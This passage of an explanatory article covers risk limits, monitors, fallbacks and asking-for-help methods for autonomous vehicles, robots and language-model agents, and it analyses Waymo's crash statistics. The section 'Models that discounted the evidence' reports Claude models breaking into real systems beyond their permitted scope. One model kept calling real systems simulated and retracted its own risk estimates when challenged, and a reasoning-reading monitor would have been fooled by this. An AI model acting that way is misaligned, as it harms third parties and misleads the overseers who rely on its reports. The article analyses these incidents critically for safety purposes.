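| Stop | 20 | 20 |
| Ask an operator who is always right | 6.6 | 18 |
| Ask an operator who misses 10% of people | 9.54 | 76.8 |

A vehicle that minimises CVaR would also ask the perfect operator, but it should require a much lower miss rate from imperfect ones. Its break-even miss rate is 0.34%, or about one person in 300.

The value of asking also depends on how uncertain the vehicle is beforehand. With a perfect operator, asking has the lowest average loss when the probability that a person is present is between 1.3% and 70%. Below that range, it is better to slow down or proceed. Above it, the vehicle should stop without waiting for an answer.

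With the operator who misses 10% of people, asking is worse than slowing down at every probability if the vehicle always obeys the answer. The vehicle can do better by treating the answer as evidence. If the probability of a person was 20% before asking and the operator reports a shadow, there is still a 2.4% chance of a person, so the vehicle should slow down instead of proceeding. Asking and then slowing or stopping, depending on the answer, has an expected loss of 15.6, compared with 20 for stopping at once.

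C. K. Chow analysed a simpler version of this choice in 1970. If every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of d, the agent should abstain whenever its probability of error exceeds d. Lin, Lan and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that this threshold is optimal for a single decision if the risk estimate is calibrated and Chow's assumptions about the losses hold. Those assumptions don't hold at the crossing, because missing a person is far worse than stopping for a shadow.

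### Monitors and fallbacks

A remote operator takes seconds to respond, but a vehicle may have to act within a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore often pair a learned component with a simple controller that they can analyse, such as one that only brakes. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, hands control to this fallback when the gap to the next car gets too small or the uncertainty estimate gets too high. The safety argument can then rest mainly on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers don't have to explain everything the learned component might do.

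The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop, and each second of delay adds 15 metres. In the Tempe crash, the deliberate one-second delay left the software 0.2 seconds before impact.

Acting early produces more false alarms. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99% of the dangerous moments but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Only about one alarm in a hundred is then real. With the losses at the crossing, a 1% chance that a person is there justifies slowing down but not stopping. A monitor that can only trigger an emergency stop would therefore overreact to nearly all its alarms.

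This is an argument for graded responses. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one in simulation. Above a risk threshold, the car's command is a mixture,

command = (1 − authority) × policy's action + authority × safety layer's action

and the safety layer's authority grows with the risk. A human can override the result at any time. Mixing is reasonable when the safety layer adds braking or limits speed, since half the correction still helps. It would be dangerous if one controller swerved left and the other right, because the average is straight on.

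The risk score in that study combines three warning signs: a gap between the planned and actual path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. It is

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

where each r is between 0 and 1 and the weights w add up to 1. Wasif and colleagues say that one strong warning is enough to raise the score. It does raise it, but only as far as that sign's own weight. With equal weights, a certain collision would produce a score of 0.33, and all three signs at their maximum would produce 0.70, so the threshold has to be set with this in mind. The car succeeded in 85% of normal tests, 80% of tests with false lidar readings and 68% of tests with disturbed steering and acceleration commands.

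A car can usually stop, though not safely on a railway line. An aircraft in flight can't, so its loss table has no row like "stop", with the same modest loss in every state. Its fallback must be able to keep flying and then land, possibly using the same faulty sensors that caused the learned component's errors. That makes the fallback more complex, and engineers need strong evidence that both it and the monitor work. The monitor must also account for the effect of switching, because handing over to a less capable controller in difficult conditions may increase the risk.

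### A safety layer that responds to uncertainty

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, studied a simulated car at intersections without traffic lights. A learned policy proposed steering and acceleration, and a safety filter made the smallest change that satisfied its constraints. The filter used a control barrier function, which is a number h that is positive when the car is safe and 0 at the boundary. For another vehicle at distance r, with a required separation of d,

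h = r² − d²

In a simple version, h may shrink by at most 10% per step:

next h ≥ 0.9 × current h

If d is 4 metres and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car 10 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 4.3 metres per second. At 5 metres, the limit is 0.9 metres per second. The car can keep approaching, but its speed limit falls as it gets closer.

A fixed rule like this applies equally to well-supported proposals and to ones that are little better than guesses. Li and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the policy's uncertainty. They trained five networks to predict the distribution of future rewards, then measured the spread of the worst quarter of outcomes and how much the networks' estimates of that quarter's average differed. The filter is looser than the fixed rule when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and stricter when it is above. Beyond the 97.5th percentile,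 the filter tightens twice as fast.

The table gives the results for trips to random destinations. "Frozen" means the car ran out of time because it made too little progress. Violations include collisions and breaches of traffic rules.

| System | Success | Frozen | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learned policy, no safety layer | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Backup policy that takes over at a risk threshold | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
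| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Li and colleagues' policy without the filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Li and colleagues' policy with the adaptive filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

With the adaptive filter, the policy had less than half as many violations as it did without a filter, though the car froze on a few more trips. The fixed filter had almost the same violation rate as the adaptive one, but mainly because the car hardly moved. In a harder task, a left turn through dense traffic, the fixed filter had fewer violations than the adaptive one (3.4% against 7.9%), but it made the car freeze in 88% of trials. Using uncertainty here let the car complete its trips without becoming much more dangerous.

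The comparison probably exaggerates that benefit. The fixed filter was also active during training, so the car barely moved and collected little experience to learn from. A policy trained without the filter and filtered only afterwards might have done better.

A more serious weakness is that the filter loosens the constraint when uncertainty is low, so it loses the guarantee that h stays positive exactly when the networks agree. If they all make the same mistake, the constraint is at its loosest. A violation rate of 4.5% per trip is also far too high for a real road.

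The whole calculation added little delay, taking 21.88 milliseconds on average and less than 60 at its peak. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in 60 milliseconds. Li and colleagues measured these times on a server processor with a powerful graphics card. They leave to future work the case where the filter demands more braking than the car can deliver, so that no permitted action satisfies the constraint.

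Somebody also has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) consider fixed thresholds impractical during training because the size of the uncertainty estimates is unknown in advance and changes as the policy learns. Their simulated car asks an expert controller for help when its uncertainty is high compared with its own recent values. It then follows the expert for a short time and waits before asking again. This raised success by 5–7% compared with the same learning method without advice.

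A relative threshold suits training, where the aim is to make good use of limited advice. It would be an odd choice for an alarm on the road, because a threshold at the 95th percentile of recent values triggers about 5% of the time both on an empty motorway and in a blizzard.

### People as the fallback

The operator at Tempe was also a fallback, but was watching a television show. A person with nothing to do for hours is likely to be inattentive when the system needs help. Improving the system makes inattention more likely because requests for help become rarer.

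Remote operators face a similar problem, because 97 of every 100 shapes at the crossing are shadows. An operator who always answers "shadow" is right 97% of the time, which might look good to a supervisor. But the expected loss is then 36, with 30 from proceeding every time and 6 from asking. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether asking the operator is worthwhile. The company needs to know how often operators miss a person who is there, which it could estimate by mixing in old images whose content is known.

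The loss from asking also changes with demand. If a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights, many vehicles may ask for help at once, and a figure of 6 measured on a normal day would be much too low just when the vehicles rely on it most.

### Robots that ask which plan to follow

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. The robot plans with a large language model, which is trained on text to predict what comes next. If someone asks for "the bowl" to be put in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, a robot that confidently picks the wrong one could start a fire.

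KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled A to E, and the model gives a probability to each letter. Conformal prediction uses 400 labelled scenarios to set a probability threshold, and the options that meet it form the prediction set. The robot carries out the plan if the set contains only one, and asks a human to choose if it contains several.

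For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct plan at any step. If that probability is above the threshold, the probabilities at all the other steps are too. One threshold therefore covers the whole task, and the stated success rate applies to complete tasks rather than individual steps.

Ren and colleagues tested this method on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. When they switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the method asked for help more often and still met its target for correct plans in a kitchen task.

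The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the target was 85% and the plans were right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo also doesn't account for the size of the losses. The robot asks for help whenever two plans remain, whether the wrong one would damage the microwave or put a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

Ren and colleagues assume that the human helps faithfully. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises this assumption and notes that KnowNo does not address how to make questions easy for people to answer. If the human in the sorting test had chosen wrongly in 10% of the trials where the robot asked, the success rate could have fallen by up to nine percentage points.

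Later systems moved the decision to ask for help closer to the robot's movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second model to detect when a robot needs help, using the probabilities of each small piece of the robot's output and how they change over time. Detailed labels of when help was needed gave the most reliable results, but coarser labels were a practical alternative when detailed ones took too much work to produce.

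In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) instead base the threshold on how often whole tasks fail. They train a small predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when this estimate is above the threshold. To choose the threshold, they run N calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures. A candidate passes if, under a binomial distribution, so few failures would be very unlikely when the true failure rate equals the maximum allowed, ε. The robot uses the passing candidate that asks for help least often.

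To pass the test, a candidate's observed failure rate must be below the certified limit by some margin. With 200 tasks, ten candidates and 90% overall confidence, a candidate can fail at most 26 tasks, or 13%, to be certified as having a failure rate of at most 20%. The margin is needed partly because ten candidates are tested, and any of them might pass by luck.

In simulated tasks, one robot model's success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when it asked an expert for help at 49% of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. Three robot models, each tested on four groups of tasks, met their targets in 11 of the 12 cases. Still, the expert made about half of the decisions and more than a quarter of the tasks failed, so a human supervisor would probably find it easier to do the job alone. The expert was another trained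 policy, whereas a person might be slow or distracted.

Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the examples that the robot consults. Over several rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. Each addition changes how the robot behaves, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, and they recalibrate with new tasks.

### Agents that can ask questions

When a robot asks which bowl to use, the answer removes uncertainty that no amount of training data would. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that this undermines the division into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty, because which label applies depends on how the conversation goes. An ambiguous request looks aleatoric, since the words don't determine what the user wants, but one question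 can settle it. A gap in knowledge looks epistemic, but it becomes irreducible in practice if the agent searches for more information and finds nothing useful.

Like Bickford Smith and colleagues, they find that the labels have conflicting meanings, even in a very simple case. Suppose a model leaves only two explanations, equally likely, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the plausible explanations, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations left. A third school measures it by how close the case is to the training data, which this example doesn't specify.

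Kirchhof and colleagues instead propose three research topics. The first is underspecification, where the user has left out information or has not fully defined the task. The second is how an agent can reduce this uncertainty by asking follow-up questions. The third is how an agent can express the remaining uncertainty in words, not only as a number, including why it is unsure and what would help.

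Kirchhof and colleagues' argument is persuasive about when to ask, because "reducible" has no fixed meaning until someone lists the available actions. It is less persuasive against using numerical estimates. An explanation helps the user, but an agent choosing between asking and acting still needs to compare the expected loss of each. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the traditional categories and numerical estimates remain useful in some areas.

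### Confidence over many steps

Agents built on language models now work through long sequences of steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. If each step has a 2% chance of failure given that all earlier steps succeeded, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An agent can therefore have good reason to be confident in each step even when the whole task will probably fail.

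Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to calculate the chance of overall success. In their example, a task has two steps, and each succeeds half the time. An agent that gives 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the figures gives 25%. But if both steps depend on the same coin landing heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

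P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, so success is positively correlated across steps, and multiplying the steps' success rates should underestimate the chance of completing them all. Lin and colleagues found this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text. In both models they tested, the product of the average success rates understated the chance of getting through more than a few steps. The effect was much weaker in chains of questions, where it appeared in only one of four conditions. When an agent greatly overestimates its chance of success, then, positive correlation cannot be the only reason, and its confidence in the separate steps is probably wrong as well.

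They also compared the confidence that agents stated at several checkpoints in real tasks with whether the tasks eventually succeeded. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Agents were also overconfident late in tasks, but averaging over all checkpoints hid this.

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain for deciding when it should ask for help, but it may be little better than a rule such as "check after step 30". Even a calibrated estimate of failure would not settle when to interrupt. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of intervening with the expected result of continuing. For example, an agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but the email is much harder to undo.

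### What is known about their attitudes to risk

An agent's decisions also depend on how it weighs bad outcomes, which developers don't specify in a language model through a loss table or a value of α. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test questions for 28 behavioural tendencies, including risk aversion. Each question offers three actions, and each tendency is described on a scale from −3 to +3. Each question has a range on this scale within which an agent should choose the right answer, so the battery can reveal too much caution as well as too little.

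The questions are new, and the paper doesn't report any model's score for risk aversion. One language model wrote the questions and another rated them. Their ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%.

An earlier study that Romero and colleagues describe used prompts to steer several models to different points on the scale, and estimated each model's position from its answers. If a few sentences in a prompt can change an agent's attitude to risk, its score under one prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave under another. The study also measured the tendency to answer without the necessary information, which is a failure to abstain. The measured tendencies helped to predict results on tests where the text provided did not contain the answer to half of the questions.

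There is no obvious way to convert a score of +2 into a value of α. A company that needs a stated level of caution would do better to specify the losses itself and enforce the decision rule outside the language model.

### Models that discounted the evidence

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an agent can badly mishandle uncertainty about its own situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

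The assessment's main concern is Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed each system output from that run, on its own, to separate instances of the same model. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such a sign in only about 1% of its actions.

Part of this gap is reasonable, since the separate instances saw none of the earlier context and the model in the run had been told that everything was simulated. But evidence accumulates, and the run lasted for 1,881 actions. If the prompt justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each independent clue was ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, three clues would make the real internet about ten times as probable as the simulation.

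At one point, researchers asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it gave 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less without new evidence. Overall, when the model reported some chance of harm and researchers challenged it in this way, it retracted the report in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

Neither figure justified continuing. Even an agent that sincerely estimated the probability at 1% should have stopped or asked. At the crossing, slowing down becomes the better choice once the probability that a person is there exceeds 0.55%, and pausing an exercise does less harm than breaking into somebody's system.

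More evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added such evidence to the record of the run at the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. The share of continuations in which the model noted that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed near 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was real did stop the model from using its original route against a real target. In this respect the model behaved like a vehicle that acts only on its best prediction.

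The model stopped in 90% of trials when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its turn, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This suggests placing checks immediately before actions that cannot be undone, rather than relying on instructions at the start of a task.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope, which is underspecification in Kirchhof and colleagues' sense, and a single question could have resolved it. An agent can also abstain only if its designers have provided a way to do so. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

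Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the scenario, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of trials, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Other language models produced many of the percentages by grading transcripts, and the answers varied with how the questions were worded. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

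The company also tested whether its monitors would have detected the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, detected them reliably. But a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the explanation that everything was simulated. The separate instances, which were given only the outputs, were much better at recognising a real system. A monitor may therefore work better if it receives the raw evidence without the agent's interpretation.

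## How low the risk must be and how much evidence shows it

Monitors, fallbacks and human help can make a learned component less dangerous, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers and regulators usually do this by setting a maximum failure rate, requiring every reasonable precaution, or comparing the machine with the people it replaces.

### Failure rates per hour

Aviation regulators expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived that number from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

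10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 was an arbitrary round number, so the limit is less precise than it looks.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the limit is one in ten million hours for SIL 3 and one in 100 million for SIL 4.

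Engineers can divide a rate among the parts of a system, and the target stays fixed however badly people perform the same task. But a limit on each vehicle does not limit the total harm. If 100,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day at the SIL 3 limit, one will have a dangerous failure every ten days on average. Passengers chose to ride and can stop, but a pedestrian on a busy street faces a risk from every passing vehicle without having agreed to it.

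### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Britain's safety regulator generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

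Suppose an extra sensor would cost a robotaxi company $20 million a year and prevent one death every two years. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $5 million a year and the sensor costs four times as much. ALARP does not specify whether four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and the company that would pay for the sensor is the first to judge. ALARP still has an advantage over a fixed target rate, because a company can't stop at the target while cheap improvements remain.

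The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability therefore matters for ALARP. He expects such measurement to be practical only for some systems, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

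### Safer than the human driver

Comparing a machine with human drivers is appealing because it helps show whether the machine would make the roads safer than they are now. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect machines to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

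*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the American traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 2.7 deaths in ten million hours of driving. A vehicle at the SIL 3 limit would therefore be safer than the average driver even if every dangerous failure killed one person.

The average driver is a low standard, however. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out that the human record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver could be less safe in a car that only matches the average. Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. It makes this comparison in simulation because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated.

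Average risk can also fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians' risk of death would rise by 50%, and they would get none of the convenience. Public consent also matters to RAND's argument for early release. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise, so a fleet released early, when it is only slightly safer than human drivers, might be shut down before it could prevent as many deaths as the model predicts.

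A regulator could reasonably combine a comparison with people as the minimum, a separate limit for pedestrians, and ALARP for whatever risk remains, because each limit addresses a different objection.

### From an hour to a single decision

An engineer who trains a classifier needs a limit on single decisions. A program makes the same mistake whenever the same input and internal state recur, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat its failures as random. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this model. If a system makes K decisions an hour and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

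1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ K · t · p

Ten decisions a second is 36,000 an hour. To stay within one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the system therefore needs

p ≤ 10⁻⁷ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹²

or 2.8 dangerous failures in a trillion decisions. Butler and Finelli's example is an aircraft controller that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At the same ten inputs a second, the limit is 2.8 in a thousand trillion.

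Research on uncertainty usually allows an error rate (α) between 0.01 and 0.1. A vehicle that recalculated a 95% prediction set ten times a second could exclude the true value 1,800 times an hour. An informative prediction set with an error rate of 2.8 in a trillion would need about 360 billion calibration cases, or ten million hours of driving at ten cases a second.

A detector can be wrong often and still meet a strict safety limit, because most wrong answers do no harm. If it misses a pedestrian in one camera frame and finds her in the next, the car loses only a tenth of a second. Suppose a crash requires ten misses in a row and each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss. The probability of ten straight misses is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Such a run would start about 3.5 times in a billion hours, which is well within the SIL 3 limit.

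Consecutive frames are nearly identical, though, so a detector that makes a mistake about a pedestrian in one frame will probably repeat it in the next, as Uber's software did at Tempe. If errors come in runs of 100, the same hourly limit allows 100 times as many wrong decisions, but averaging over a second of video no longer removes them.

Counting dangerous situations is more useful than counting frames. Suppose a vehicle meets one unclear shape an hour, like the one at the crossing, and 3% of such shapes are people. It then meets a person this way every 33 hours on average, and to stay within the SIL 3 limit it may mishandle at most one in 300,000 of these encounters.

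Correlated failures also limit how much redundancy reduces risk. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. If just 1% of one channel's failures also disable the other, the joint rate rises to about one in a million hours, a hundred times higher. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, even when separate teams write the programs. There is even less reason to assume that two neural networks trained on the same data fail independently.

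A fallback affects the calculation in a similar way. If a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to contain one such error in 10,000, the whole system fails once in ten million hours. Engineers can test whether the learned component meets its target of one error in 1,000 hours. But they also need evidence for the one in 10,000, and it must come from cases where the learned component has gone wrong. Waiting for enough of those cases on the road would take as long as testing the whole system. The fallback therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can provoke the errors artificially, or can analyse the monitor and fallback without relying on trials.

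### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and has completed n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p follows from the same condition as for the 30 shadows:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

For the 30 shadows, the rule of three gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in the record and to 6.3/n with two. The table applies the rule to the hourly limits.

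| Limit | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about their aircraft controller. If it exactly met its target, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

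Developers fix faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use that history to estimate future reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. That seems right for claims about measured performance, but a very low target can still guide a design, for example by ruling out any arrangement in which one broken sensor causes a crash.

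Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to cars. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, a fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, since any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths.

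Showing that a fleet is better than people takes longer if the advantage is small. Let H be the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The upper 95% confidence limit on the fleet's rate should fall below H after about

n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

miles. For a fleet that is 20% safer, this gives 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND. That paper objects that such calculations use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for very safe fleets. For one that is 80% safer, the formula gives 78 million miles, although even a perfect record proves nothing before 275 million. It matters less for the 5 billion miles, over which a fleet would have about 43 deaths.

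### What Waymo's miles have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places. The comparison leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. For injuries, Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

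| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

(The intervals are approximate. They come from a Poisson calculation on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, and treat the human rates as exact.)

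The injury and airbag results include enough crashes that chance is unlikely to explain them. The serious-injury result implies only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction is clearly large, but its exact size is sensitive to individual crashes. Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't obtain the report. If three of the "unknown" crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90% instead of 95%.

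Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, but human drivers often report nothing. The three researchers therefore read the description of every crash and excluded those for which they judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police. This removed 78% of the driverless crashes in their sample. Their judgements were subjective, but the crashes they kept were much more likely to have involved the police than the ones they excluded.

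That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Waymo had 14 crashes with a known injury, a rate 81% below the human one (68–89%), and another seven in which nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. Counting every unknown case as an injury, for both Waymo and human drivers, would reduce the 81% to about 75%.

The two studies agree on the overall injury reduction even though their human benchmarks differ greatly. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes probably explain part of the difference. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injuries in the city, and Teoh and colleagues estimate about 76%, so figures for single cities deserve less trust than the total.

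Data from more miles has settled some questions that were open in 2024. Teoh and colleagues found only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, so their uncertainty intervals included both a much lower crash rate than that of human drivers and a higher one. Waymo now counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and nine with cyclists where they would have had 65. Smaller samples can still mislead. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

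It is not yet clear whether Waymo's fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none, but at the human rate in their data Waymo would have had only 1.1, and a fleet no safer than people would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes. A fleet with at most one over that distance would meet the usual standard of evidence for being safer than people, and a fleet with two would fall just short. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a significant result and does not report fatal crashes as a separate category.

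About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues included were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't be the main reason injuries fell, because airbag crashes fell by as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. But the results don't cover snow or other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to include, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage. Its findings fit the Waymo studies, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often.

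Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but it is not evidence for a SIL 3 failure rate. At 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours to drive, and even a perfect record over that time would only bound the rate of dangerous failures at 2.8 per ten million hours.

### Simulating the rare failures

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than a road does. Suppose a pedestrian steps out without warning in one encounter in a million, and the car hits one in ten of those who do. Ordinary simulation would need a billion encounters to produce 100 collisions. An engineer can instead make half of the simulated pedestrians step out, and then count each collision as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two millionths, of a collision. About 2,000 encounters now produce 100 collisions, and the estimate is

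100 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) / 2,000 = 10⁻⁷ per encounter

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It reduces the work by a factor of 500,000, but the result depends on the one-in-a-million figure being correct. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The simulated sensors and pedestrians must also resemble real ones.

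Replaying real crashes avoids guessing how often they happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because the original crashes all involved human drivers, the replays cannot include failures that only a machine would cause, such as discarding a pedestrian's tracking history because her label changed.

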